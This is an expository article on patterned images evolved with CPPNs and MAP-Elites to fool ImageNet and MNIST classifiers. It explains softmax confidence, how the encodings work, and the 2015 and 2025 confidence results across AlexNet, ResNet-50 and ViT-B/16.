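# Patterned images evolved to fool image classifiers, and what they show about the features classifiers use

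## What is a regular fooling image?

A fooling image is one that a classifier assigns with high confidence to a class that people do not recognise in it. Some fooling images look like television static. Others are regular, meaning that they have compressible structure such as symmetry or repetition, and look like orderly abstract patterns. One regular image has red, stitch-like lines on a white background. AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, labelled it "baseball" with at least 99.6% confidence.

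Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune presented this image in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, along with many others, including a "starfish" in orange and blue and a "remote control" that is a grid of buttons. Anh Nguyen and Jeff Clune worked at the University of Wyoming and Jason Yosinski at Cornell. They released the paper in December 2014 and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2015. They fooled the network by accident. "We had hoped the resultant images would be recognizable," they wrote. They had some reason to hope so, because users of a website called Picbreeder had already bred pictures with the same image encoding, and an ImageNet-trained network often gave those pictures labels close to the ones people chose. Instead, the network was nearly certain about pictures in which a person sees only a pattern.

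In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the procedure on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. All three could be fooled, though to different degrees.

### Class scores and confidence

An image enters a classifier as a grid of pixel values. The network transforms that grid layer by layer and ends with one number for each class on its list. This number is the class score, or logit. It can be any real number, positive or negative, and it has no fixed meaning on its own. A last step, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities. With $K$ classes and scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the confidence for class $i$ is

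$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the $K$ results add up to 1. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a picture that scores 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, so the confidences are 21%, 69% and 10%.

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 10 from each score in the example gives −9.0, −7.8 and −9.7, and the confidence for chicken is still 69%. A softmax output therefore doesn't show whether the picture matched "chicken" well or only matched it less badly than "cat" and "dog". This also applies with 1,000 classes. If the other 999 classes all have equal scores, "baseball" reaches 99.6% when its score is about 12.4 higher than theirs. An image can produce that gap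 by raising the baseball score, lowering the other 999, or both.

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) plotted AlexNet's class scores for fooling images from Nguyen and colleagues and saw signs of lowered scores for rival classes. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks, whales and large fish. The fooling images lacked this pattern of related scores, and many showed wide bands of very low ones. Bendale and Boult thought the bands were a likely by-product of softmax, since smaller rival scores shrink the denominator. This is an interpretation of the plots, and they did not measure how much of the confidence came from the low scores. Still, it is a good reason not to take a score of 99.6% for "baseball" to mean that the image looks very much like a baseball.

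The formula also has no entry for "none of these". In one of Bendale and Boult's examples, AlexNet labelled a photograph of rocks "baseball" because some class on the list has to rank first. A softmax classifier could in principle respond to a strange image by spreading its probability evenly, at 0.1% per class. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes something close to this as the desirable output for "rubbish-class" inputs, which a person would place in none of the categories. But ordinary training doesn't teach a network to do this, because every training image has a correct answer on the list.

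One partial fix is to add an extra class for "other", although, as Bendale and Boult point out, nobody can collect examples of every unknown object. Another is to remove the competition between classes by giving each its own yes-or-no output, so that a low score for one class no longer raises the others. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) includes this approach in its comparison of ways to detect unfamiliar inputs to plant-disease classifiers. Many classifiers still have neither fix. For example, the document classifiers in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) choose among 16 categories and were not trained to output "other".

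The name "confidence" is still in use, but it therefore somewhat overstates what $p_i$ measures. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects warnings on this point from papers published between 2016 and 2024, several of which say that readers mistake the softmax output for a measure of the model's certainty.

Most of the work on fooling images uses two datasets and two networks:

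- ImageNet, in the 1,000-class version that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe, is a collection of photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each with one hand-assigned object label, and its 2012 edition has about 1.3 million training images.
- MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training.
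- AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced, is a convolutional network (one whose early layers slide small filters across the image) with 60 million parameters and a 1,000-way softmax at the end.
- LeNet is an older and much smaller convolutional network for reading digits.

Nguyen and colleagues used pretrained copies of both networks. Their LeNet misclassified 0.94% of MNIST digits. Their AlexNet gave the wrong top label to 42.6% of ImageNet test photographs, an error rate that was low for its time but high by later standards.

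### How fooling images differ from adversarial perturbations

A year before the evolved baseball, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported a different way to make a classifier go wrong. They started from a photograph that the network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to its pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. To a person, the altered photographs looked the same as the originals. They called these photographs adversarial examples, and the change itself is an adversarial perturbation.

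An adversarial example is $\tilde{x} = x + r$, where $x$ is a real image and $r$ is small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines the phenomenon by the small distance between $x$ and $\tilde{x}$. A fooling image has no $x$, because the search that produces it starts from noise or a simple generated pattern and never uses a photograph. A person still sees the lion in an adversarial example that the network labels a library, but sees no object in the evolved baseball.

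Adversarial examples lie very close to real photographs, so they show how small a change to a photograph can flip a classifier's output. Fooling images lie far from the training photographs, in parts of the space of possible images where the classifier has never had feedback. Gupta and colleagues consider fooling the more severe failure in some respects, because the classifier answers confidently even though the input isn't based on a natural image.

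The definition of a fooling image is also the looser of the two. Researchers can compute the size of a perturbation, but whether people recognise the class in an image depends on who they are and what they know. Nguyen and colleagues concede that many of the images begin to make sense once a viewer learns the label, and that a few do resemble their class.

### Evolutionary search

Nguyen and colleagues made their regular images with an evolutionary algorithm, a search method modeled on Darwinian evolution. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe its parts in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. A genome is a data structure that encodes one candidate solution. Replication copies the genome, and mutation randomly changes parts of the copy. Selection determines which candidates survive to be copied again, usually using a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate.

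For fooling images the candidate is a picture and its fitness is the classifier's confidence in a target class. One step of a search for a "baseball" goes roughly like this:

1. The algorithm copies the genome of an existing picture and mutates the copy.
2. It draws the picture that the mutated genome encodes and feeds it to the classifier.
3. If the confidence for "baseball" is higher than for the best picture so far, the new picture takes its place. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.

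After thousands of rounds, the surviving picture can score very high even though every change was random. The algorithm needs only the classifier's output, not its weights. The experiments used a variant called MAP-Elites, which ran the search for all classes at once. The genome of each regular picture was a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which tends to produce symmetric and repetitive images.

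A known weakness of such fitness functions is that evolution can maximise them without producing what the researchers wanted. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes about surprises in digital evolution, and one of their four categories is for cases like this. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and defined fitness as average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Early runs produced tall, rigid bodies that gained their speed by falling over. The fooling images are quite a good example of the same weakness. The researchers wanted a picture of a baseball, but the fitness function rewarded a high softmax output for "baseball", whether or not the picture looked like a baseball to a person.

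### Discriminative features

According to Nguyen and colleagues, evolution can satisfy this fitness function by producing only features that are discriminative for the class. A discriminative feature separates one class from the others on the list, whether or not it is enough to make the object recognisable. Red stitching on white is a plausible example. Few of the other 999 ImageNet classes have it, so it is strong evidence for "baseball", even though a baseball also has to be a ball of a certain size with its seams in a certain arrangement. All baseballs are round, but so are golf balls and volleyballs, so roundness alone does little to tell them apart.

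The softmax formula partly supports this idea, because confidence in a class depends on how far its score exceeds the scores of other classes. A property that few classes share can therefore raise confidence much more than a common one, which raises many scores together. Photographs of baseballs normally show the stitching, roundness and size together, so a classifier that relied almost entirely on stitching could still label most of them correctly. An evolved image can include the stitching without the roundness or size.

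This account is still a hypothesis. People notice the stitches after reading the label, but the network's confidence may come from something else in the picture, such as the exact shade of red or a fine pattern that people overlook. Testing the hypothesis requires removing the stitches and measuring the confidence again.

It helps to separate the kinds of property that a picture can keep or lose:

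| Term | Meaning | In a baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | The look of a surface, regardless of where each detail sits | Smooth white leather with small red marks |
| Local shape | The form of parts and short contours | A single stitch, or a short stretch of curved seam |
| Global shape | The outline and overall arrangement of the object | A disc with two seams that curve across it |

The evolved baseball has something like the local shape of the stitches, and perhaps some of the texture, but not the global shape. Images like it led Nguyen and colleagues to suspect that networks learn low-level and middle-level features "rather than the global structure of objects". Later researchers studied the narrower question of whether classifiers have a texture bias, which is a tendency to classify by texture when texture and object shape point to different classes.

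### Two readings of the images

On one reading, the images show what the classifier has learned. If the network relies on stitching to recognise baseballs, a search for images that maximise its confidence will produce stitching. Nguyen and colleagues themselves described their method as a new technique for visualising the features that networks learn.

The other reading is that a classifier may give high confidence to a great many images unlike its training data, with or without stitches, and the evolved patterns are just the ones this search could produce. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for this within weeks. They thought the images' rich geometric structure came from the search procedure, and that images without such structure could also cause false positives. Their experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, another set of small images, and they acknowledged that ImageNet might be different.

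The two readings are compatible, and Nguyen and colleagues drew on both. Their leading explanation for the high confidence was that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, so the region it assigns to "baseball" can be far larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy. An image could be deep inside that region because it has stitches or because of something no person would connect with baseball. But the readings lead to different predictions. If the patterns are learned features, removing stitches should lower the confidence, a separately trained network should often agree on the label, and people should have some chance of guessing the class from the picture. If the patterns are mostly a product of the drawing method, a different method should reach the same confidence with pictures that contain no stitches.

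## How is a patterned image encoded and evolved?

The stitches on the evolved baseball could come from the classifier or from the drawing method, depending partly on what the drawing method tends to draw anyway. A separate compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) draws each regular image by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. Evolution changes this network but not the classifier's weights.

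### From coordinates to colours

To draw a picture, a program runs the same CPPN once for every pixel, so a picture of 256 × 256 pixels takes 65,536 runs. The inputs are the pixel's horizontal position $x$ and vertical position $y$. For the greyscale digits of MNIST, the network returns a single number, the shade of grey. For ImageNet, it returns three numbers: the hue (where the colour lies on the colour wheel), the saturation (how vivid the colour is) and the value (how bright it is).

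Inside the network, nodes pass numbers forward along weighted connections. Each node multiplies every incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and applies a function to the sum. An ordinary neural network usually has the same function in most of its nodes. In the CPPNs that Nguyen and colleagues evolved, each node could have any one of four:

| Function | What it does to its input | Typical effect on the picture |
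|---|---|---|
| Sine | Rises and falls in regular waves | Repetition, such as stripes |
| Gaussian | Peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides | Mirror symmetry |
| Sigmoid | Climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 | An edge between two regions |
| Linear | Passes the sum on in proportion | A gradual ramp |

Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist then at the University of Central Florida, proposed CPPNs in *Compositional pattern producing networks* (2007) as a simplified model of how an embryo develops. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Regularity Without Development* (2006), gives the example of a fruit fly. Chemical gradients in the egg mark out the main axes of the body, and further gradients then divide it into segments, each with its own local axes. Stanley observed that simple functions of position do much the same job. A sine of the head-to-tail position marks off repeating segments. A Gaussian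 of the left-to-right position peaks at the midline and falls off equally on both sides, which is what a body with two matching halves needs.

Earlier models of development simulated growth, with neighbouring cells affecting one another over time. A CPPN instead computes each pixel independently, and neighbouring pixels fit together only because the same formula produces them. A CPPN therefore has no fixed resolution, and a program can draw the same picture at 28 × 28 or 2,800 × 2,800 pixels by changing the number of positions at which it runs the network.

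### A worked example

Take a greyscale picture in which $x$ and $y$ both run from −1 to 1. Let the network have one Gaussian node, one sine node and a sigmoid output:

$$g = e^{-(2x)^2}, \qquad s = \sin(6\pi y), \qquad \text{brightness} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4gs}}$$

A brightness of 0 is black and a brightness of 1 is white. A few positions are enough to see the pattern:

| $x$ | $y$ | $g$ | $s$ | Brightness |
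|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0 | −1/12 | 1 | −1 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 or −0.5 | 1/12 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 1 or −1 | 1/12 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.52 |

Squaring removes the sign of $x$, so the left half of the picture mirrors the right half. The sine completes a full cycle each time $y$ increases by 1/3, and the picture is 2 units tall, so it contains six bright horizontal bars alternating with six dark ones. The bars have the most contrast in the middle and fade to mid-grey at the sides, where $g$ is close to 0.

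The number of bars depends on a single weight, the 6π on the connection from $y$ to the sine node. If a mutation doubles it to 12π, the picture has twelve thinner bars. The brightness at (0, 1/12) drops from 0.98 to 0.50, and nearly every other pixel changes too, but the image is still orderly and mirror-symmetric.

(The example takes one liberty. It multiplies $g$ by $s$, whereas a node in a standard CPPN adds its weighted inputs. With $4g + 4s$ in place of $4gs$, the picture would have the same mirror symmetry and the same six repeats, but with a bright column down the middle in place of the fade at the sides.)

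Regularities like these also tend to survive as the network grows. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, point out that a node placed after a symmetric node can inherit its symmetry. In the example, all information about $x$ reaches the output through the Gaussian, so anything later mutations add after it will be symmetric too. The symmetry becomes imperfect only if a new connection brings in the raw value of $x$ by another route.

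The same mixing of inputs produces repetition with variation. Stanley fed a CPPN sin(10$x$), sin(10$y$) and the distance from the centre of the picture. The sine inputs repeat across the image but the distance doesn't, so the CPPN produced a grid of similar motifs that differed slightly. A CPPN can therefore easily produce a grid of near-identical buttons, like the one AlexNet labelled "remote control", whichever classifier is scoring the image.

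Stanley also did 20 separate runs in which a person chose the parents by eye, and left-right symmetry appeared within three generations every time. Many of the random starting pictures had no such symmetry, so the encoding does not force it. Because the person was looking for symmetry, the runs show that it is easy to reach, but not how often it would spread without anyone selecting it.

### Direct and indirect encoding

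*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) defines a direct encoding as one in which each element of the genome specifies an independent part of the result. In an indirect encoding, one piece of the genome can affect many parts. A CPPN encodes a picture indirectly, since a single weight affects pixels throughout the picture.

Nguyen and colleagues also evolved pictures with a direct encoding, for comparison. The genome was a plain list of pixel values. On MNIST this meant 28 × 28 = 784 numbers, and on ImageNet it meant 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608. Each number started at a random value between 0 and 255, so the search began from static. A mutation then worked as follows:

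1. For each number separately, the program decided at random whether to change it. The probability was 10% at the start, so a typical mutation changed about 19,700 of the 196,608 numbers.
2. It shifted each chosen number by a random amount, using polynomial mutation, an operator that makes small shifts more likely than large ones.

The 10% rate halved every 1,000 generations.

Nothing in the direct encoding links a pixel to its neighbours. To draw one red stitch, the search has to find suitable values for each of its pixels separately, then do the same for the next stitch. A CPPN can sometimes add a whole row of stitches by changing one weight. But the direct encoding can represent every possible picture, whereas a small CPPN can't, nor can it easily change one pixel without changing others.

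The halving schedule slightly complicates the comparison between the two encodings. On ImageNet, the direct runs lasted 20,000 generations. From generation 15,000 onwards, each mutation under the stated schedule changes less than one number on average, so the last quarter of each run could hardly have improved the pictures. The directly encoded images reached far lower confidence on ImageNet than the CPPN images did, and some of that gap may come from the schedule rather than the encoding.

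In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) warned that indirect encodings can bias a search in unpredictable ways, because the genome doesn't map directly onto the result. They were writing about evolving neural networks, not pictures, and they gave their own method, NEAT, a direct encoding to avoid this bias. A NEAT genome lists every node and connection in a network. When the network is a CPPN, the genome encodes the network directly but the picture indirectly. The bias enters when a few nodes and weights are turned into thousands of pixels.

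### How the network grows

NEAT stands for NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies, and it evolves the structure of a network along with its weights. The CPPNs of Nguyen and colleagues followed its custom of starting with no hidden nodes, which means that $x$ and $y$ connect straight to the outputs. A network like this can draw very little. With a linear or sigmoid output it gives a ramp from dark to light, and with a sine output it gives parallel stripes. Everything more complicated has to come from mutations, of which NEAT has three main kinds:

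- A weight mutation adjusts the strength of an existing connection, or occasionally replaces it with a random value.
- An add-connection mutation links two nodes that had no connection between them, with a random weight.
- An add-node mutation splits an existing connection. It disables the old connection and puts a new node in its place. The connection into the new node gets a weight of 1, and the connection out of it gets the old weight.

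In the original NEAT, every node used a sigmoid function. The version for CPPNs gives each new node a function chosen at random from the available set.

Stanley and Miikkulainen chose the weights for the add-node mutation so that a new node would disturb the network as little as possible at first. Suppose an early CPPN for the bar picture has only the connection from $y$ to a sigmoid output, with weight 4, so that the picture is a ramp and its brightness at $y = 1$ is 0.98. An add-node mutation then inserts a sine node. The output changes from sigmoid(4$y$) to sigmoid(4 sin $y$), and the brightness at $y = 1$ becomes 0.97, so the picture looks almost the same. But the weight into the sine node can now mutate too, and as it increases from 1 towards 6π (about 18.8), the ramp bends into more and more bars. Some new nodes change the picture more at first. A Gaussian node in the same place would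 replace the ramp with a picture that is bright in the middle and only slightly darker at the top and bottom.

Evolution starts with small networks because they have few numbers to search over. Each new gene adds a dimension to the search, and it lasts only if the resulting network does well. On a simple logic problem that needs at least one hidden node, NEAT succeeded in all 100 runs and used 2.35 hidden nodes on average, so it seems to keep networks compact. In Stanley's picture-breeding experiments, a CPPN for a spaceship grew from four hidden nodes to nine. The final version had wings, tail fins and a cockpit, and needed only 38 connections. A directly encoded ImageNet picture needs about 5,000 times as many numbers, though the comparison is rough because the spaceship was greyscale.

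Because the networks start simple and grow more complex, the search produces simple, regular images first, and later images add detail to that regularity. If a plain striped pattern happens to score well for some class, the search can settle on it before any network is complex enough to produce an image of an object.

The full NEAT method also gives each new gene a serial number, so that when two networks mate, the program can line up the genes that share an origin. It sorts networks into species that compete mostly among themselves, because a new node often lowers fitness until its weights have adjusted. In the search that Nguyen and colleagues describe, each new picture has a single parent, so the program doesn't need to line up genes. The niches of MAP-Elites probably give unfinished networks some of the protection that species give them in NEAT.

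### One search for 1,000 classes

MAP-Elites is an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best individual found so far in each of many niches. In the general version of Mouret and Clune, a niche is a combination of properties that the user cares about. A search for fast robots might keep the fastest tall and heavy robot, the fastest tall and light robot, and so on. For the fooling images the niches are simply the classes, which makes 1,000 of them on ImageNet. The procedure goes like this:

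1. Create a set of random genomes, draw their pictures and run the classifier on each one. For each class, store the picture with the highest confidence as that class's champion.
2. Pick one of the stored champions at random.
3. Copy its genome and mutate the copy.
4. Draw the new picture and run the classifier on it, which gives 1,000 confidences. (On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence over ten crops: the centre, the four corners and the mirror images of all five.)
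5. Compare each confidence with that of the current champion for the same class. Wherever the new picture scores higher, it becomes the champion.
6. Go back to step 2.

Step 5 covers every class, so an image bred for one class can become the champion of another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mutated copy of the "baseball" champion scores 20% for "baseball", well below its parent's 60%. A search for baseballs alone would discard it. But if it also scores 15% for "volleyball", and the current volleyball champion scores only 8%, it replaces that champion. Its descendants can then improve as volleyballs, and one of them may later become the new "baseball" champion with a design that the original line would never have reached.

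The softmax function limits how often this can happen, because it makes the confidences for one picture add up to 100%. A picture that beats one champion scoring above 50% therefore cannot beat another that also scores above 50%. Early in a run, when most champions score a few per cent, a single picture can win many classes at once. Later, a new picture usually wins one class or none.

Mouret and Clune call this "goal switching" and think it helps the search escape dead ends. They cite as evidence a related experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each niche than separate searches did. Goal switching seems to matter less for the fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues say, without showing the data, that evolving towards one class at a time gave the same results but took more computation than MAP-Elites. A quirk of the shared archive is therefore unlikely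 to be the only reason the images fool the classifier.

The classes share an archive, so the champions from one run are often related, and two classes may have similar pictures partly because one picture descends from the other. This limits what can be learned about the classes from a single run. If stitch-like lines appeared for "baseball" in one run, the image could simply have inherited them from an ancestor. Seeing them again in runs with no common ancestors would be much better evidence that the classifier responds to them.

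### Picbreeder

The main evidence that CPPNs can draw recognisable things comes from Picbreeder, a picture-breeding website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. It used CPPNs and a form of NEAT, but people chose the parents and no classifier took part. This suggests that limits on what CPPNs can draw don't explain why the CPPN images are unrecognisable.

In Picbreeder, a user saw 15 pictures, clicked on one or more of them, and got a new set of mutated offspring. The user could publish a picture that was good enough, and anyone else could continue breeding from it. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, call this branching. Branching helped because a single person breeding pictures by hand usually tires after 10 to 20 generations. By the time of their paper, users had published over 7,000 pictures, from more than 140,000 generations in total. A later dataset holds 9,758 published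 pictures and their ancestry, according to Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, who reran Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of people.

The results include recognisable skulls, cars and butterflies. Each hidden node in a network returns a number for every pixel, so a program can display the node's output as an image. In some of the networks, these images show how the final picture is formed. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) do this for a Picbreeder butterfly in *Are UFOs Real?* and find that many individual nodes already produce highly symmetric patterns.

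Kumar and colleagues took the CPPN that draws a Picbreeder skull and varied its weights one at a time. One weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink, while the rest of the image stayed a skull. They then trained a second CPPN by gradient descent to reproduce the same skull. The two pictures look identical, but changing any single weight of the second network distorts the skull in meaningless ways. As in the bar example, one change to an indirect encoding affects the whole picture, but whether the effect is orderly also depends on how the network got its weights.

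Classifiers often label Picbreeder images sensibly, which Nguyen and colleagues call an existence proof that both people and classifiers can recognise some CPPN images. They present examples rather than a success rate, so this shows only that such images exist. The two sets of CPPNs also differed slightly. Picbreeder's networks received the pixel's distance from the centre as an extra input, which makes round shapes easier to draw, whereas Nguyen and colleagues list only $x$ and $y$ as inputs for their own.

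A bigger limitation is that recognisable pictures are very rare among those CPPNs can draw. Kumar and colleagues describe the vast majority as uninterpretable blobs. Picbreeder's users mostly found recognisable ones by following up on surprises, such as a mutation that made an egg look like a teapot. Aiming for a particular picture works much worse. Earle and colleagues cite earlier work in which evolution with a single objective failed to recreate known Picbreeder images, even with the finished image as the target. Algorithms that keep a diverse collection of images, as MAP-Elites does, have helped.

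So the encoding can draw recognisable objects, and its limits alone don't explain why the fooling images look so abstract. This may be partly because such objects are hard to find, but the fitness function would stop the search early even if they were easy to find. A Picbreeder user could keep improving a picture until it looked right, whereas an abstract pattern that the classifier already labels "baseball" with 99.99% confidence can gain at most 0.01 percentage points by becoming round.

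## How confident are classifiers in these images?

In 2015, confidence seemed to depend mainly on how the images were encoded. On ImageNet, AlexNet was about as confident in CPPN images as in photographs it labelled correctly, and much less confident in evolved static. A replication ten years later found that much of this difference came from how long the search ran and which network it targeted.

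### The 2015 experiments

Nguyen and colleagues began with LeNet and the ten digits of MNIST. With the direct encoding, every run produced an image for each digit at 99.99% confidence or more in fewer than 50 generations, and the images looked like static. The CPPN images reached 99.99% in only a few generations. They had more strokes and bars, but people still couldn't read them as digits. By generation 200, the median confidence was 99.99% with either encoding.

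One possible reason was the small size of MNIST. A network trained on only 60,000 small images may overfit, meaning it learns quirks of those images that don't hold for digits in general. ImageNet has more than 20 times as many images, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment on AlexNet, with five runs for each encoding. They also measured AlexNet's confidence on the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, which it had not trained on.

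| Images | AlexNet's median confidence |
|---|---|
| CPPN images after 5,000 generations | 88.11% |
| Directly encoded images after 20,000 generations | 21.59% |
| All validation photographs | 60.3% |
| Photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly | 86.7% |
| Photographs that AlexNet labelled wrongly | 33.7% |

The medians for evolved images cover all 1,000 classes, but confidence varied widely between classes. The direct encoding failed for most classes but reached at least 99% confidence in 45. The CPPN runs found high-confidence images for most classes, many at 99.99% or more.

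A larger dataset did not prevent fooling, though it may have made it harder. The effect of dataset size is hard to isolate because the ImageNet and MNIST tests also differed in other ways. An ImageNet picture has about 250 times as many numbers to evolve under the direct encoding, the target class competes with 999 other classes instead of nine, and AlexNet is a much bigger network than LeNet.

Even in 2015, another result suggested that the 21.59% reflected the search method more than AlexNet. Nguyen and colleagues made a third kind of fooling image by gradient ascent, which uses the network's weights to calculate how to change every pixel at once to raise the confidence. These images were also made without a CPPN, and people mostly couldn't recognise them, but they reached 99.99% confidence for the 20 example classes in the paper. So AlexNet would label irregular images with near certainty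 in at least those classes, but randomly mutating single pixels usually didn't find such images in the time available.

Nguyen and colleagues describe 88.11% as comparable to the confidence for real images. The levels are similar, but each evolved image is the best for its class out of about two million pictures, while the photographs were not selected by score. The validation set has 50 photographs per class, and keeping only the highest-scoring one in each class would almost certainly raise the median well above 86.7%.

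A program could filter out doubtful answers by ignoring every label with confidence below 88%. It would discard more than half of the real photographs, whose median confidence is 60.3%, and accept the evolved images for roughly half of the classes.

### The dog and cat classes

AlexNet's confidence in the CPPN images was much lower for dogs and cats than for the other classes. Dogs and cats are classes 157 to 286 in ImageNet's numbering, many of them separate breeds, and their confidences form a visible low band in the results. Nguyen and colleagues give two possible explanations, which could both be true.

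One possible explanation for why AlexNet is harder to fool with images of dogs and cats is that it was trained on more photographs of them. Each class has about 1,300 training photographs, so the 130 dog and cat classes contain roughly 170,000 photographs of fairly similar animals. To tell the breeds apart, the network may use more of its units for dogs and cats than for other kinds of object. It may also overfit less on them. If this is right, larger training sets should make classifiers harder to fool.

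The other explanation is competition under softmax. An image can only get high confidence for "Japanese spaniel" if it scores much lower for "Blenheim spaniel" and every other similar breed. If an image has equal scores for these two spaniels, far above the scores for everything else, each gets 50%. A mutation that makes the picture more like a spaniel in general raises both scores together, so the confidence stays at 50%. To reach 99%, the Japanese spaniel's score has to exceed the Blenheim spaniel's by about 4.6, so the search has to find a property that separates the two breeds. With ten equally close breeds, the confidence starts at 10% and the required lead is about 6.8. On this account, a longer list of similar classes makes fooling harder.

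The distribution of the remaining probability could distinguish between the explanations. If a failed "Japanese spaniel" image gets 10% for its target class and most of the other 90% is spread over other dogs, the problem is competition among dog classes. If the 90% is spread over unrelated objects, AlexNet is hard to fool with dog-like images at all. The published results for the band give only the confidence in the target class.

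Evolved images can sometimes score highly for a breed despite competition from similar breeds. In one run, evolution found a type of image that scored highly for three breeds of small, fluffy dog. No single image can have high confidence for all three, so these must have been three variants of a common design, with small differences that shifted the confidence from one breed to another.

### The 2025 re-implementation

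Gupta and colleagues ran both kinds of search again on AlexNet, and then on two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50, from 2015, is a much deeper convolutional network. ViT-B/16, from 2020, is a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It can relate any patch to any other from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network starts with small filters that each cover one neighbourhood. All three networks had only their usual ImageNet training (retraining them on fooling images gave mixed results).

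Each search had an original budget, copied from 2015, and an extended one. Gupta and colleagues measure a budget in queries per class, where a query is one picture that the classifier scores. The total number of queries is the population size times the number of generations, and dividing by 1,000 gives the average per class:

| Search | Population | Generations | Queries per class |
|---|---|---|---|
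| CPPN, original | 400 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Direct, original | 400 | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Either encoding, extended | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

This average measures computational effort. Because the classes share one search, any of the two million pictures in the original CPPN search could have become the highest-scoring "baseball" image.

The next table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes and five repetitions of each experiment:

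| Network | CPPN, original | Direct, original | CPPN, extended | Direct, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 25.89% | 99.15% | 99.91% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 28.67% | 81.82% | 79.51% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 95.08% | 92.41% | 99.49% |

Gupta and colleagues used a different trained copy of AlexNet, but at the original budgets their AlexNet results are close to the 88.11% and 21.59% reported in 2015. The earlier results are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one set of weights or one piece of software.

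With the extended query budget, AlexNet's confidence in directly encoded images rises from 25.89% to 99.91%, slightly above its confidence in the CPPN images. On ResNet-50, the CPPNs' lead shrinks from 23 percentage points to about two. With enough queries, both static and orderly patterns fool AlexNet, though a reader of the 2015 paper could easily have concluded that static mostly does not.

On ViT-B/16, the regular images made with CPPNs never had an advantage in confidence over the directly encoded static. The original budgets gave the direct encoding four times as many queries, but it also produced higher confidence when both encodings had 50,000 per class. Its median after 8,000 queries was already higher than the CPPN median after 50,000. The advantage that regular images had in 2015 therefore depended on both the budget and the network. This weakens one argument that classifiers rely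 on the motifs in these pictures, because static reached high confidence without repeated stitches or buttons.

CPPNs still need fewer queries on the two convolutional networks. With a quarter of the queries, they raised AlexNet's confidence to 90.81%, while the direct encoding reached 25.89%. Stanley's CPPNs can change a whole pattern with one mutation, which probably helps here, though apparently much less against ViT-B/16.

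Even this advantage disappears when the searches are compared by running time, because drawing the CPPN pictures pixel by pixel was slow in these experiments. On an Nvidia H200 GPU, the original CPPN search on AlexNet took 2.81 hours, while the extended direct search took 1.92 hours despite scoring 25 times as many pictures. The extended CPPN search took 73.8 hours. These times depend heavily on the software, and a faster CPPN program could reduce the difference.

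It is less clear why the extended budget helped the direct encoding so much, because Gupta and colleagues increased the population and the number of generations together. If they also kept the 2015 schedule of halving mutation rates, mutations would have changed almost nothing for most of the 50,000 generations, and most of the improvement would have come from the larger population.

Gupta and colleagues also report a success rate, the share of classes for which the search found a fooling image within its budget. With the extended budget, it was at least 96% for every network and encoding. Success most likely means that the target class ranked first. It can't require high confidence, because the original direct search on AlexNet had a success rate of 65.4% with a median confidence of only 25.89%. In the original CPPN search, ResNet-50 had a success rate of 87% with a median confidence of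 51.62%. In many of these cases, the network gave the wrong label with moderate confidence.

By median confidence, ResNet-50 was the hardest of the three to fool in every column except the original direct search, where AlexNet's median was slightly lower. Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 the most vulnerable. This is true for directly encoded images and for SPOOF, their own method of editing a few pixels on a blank canvas, but for CPPN images AlexNet has the higher median at both budgets. The ranking also needs some caution, because networks differ in how confident they are about ordinary photographs. A median of 80% could be more remarkable for a network that rarely goes above 70% on photographs than for one that usually gives 95%. The AlexNet of 2015 has a baseline of 60.3%, but Gupta and colleagues don't give one for their three networks.

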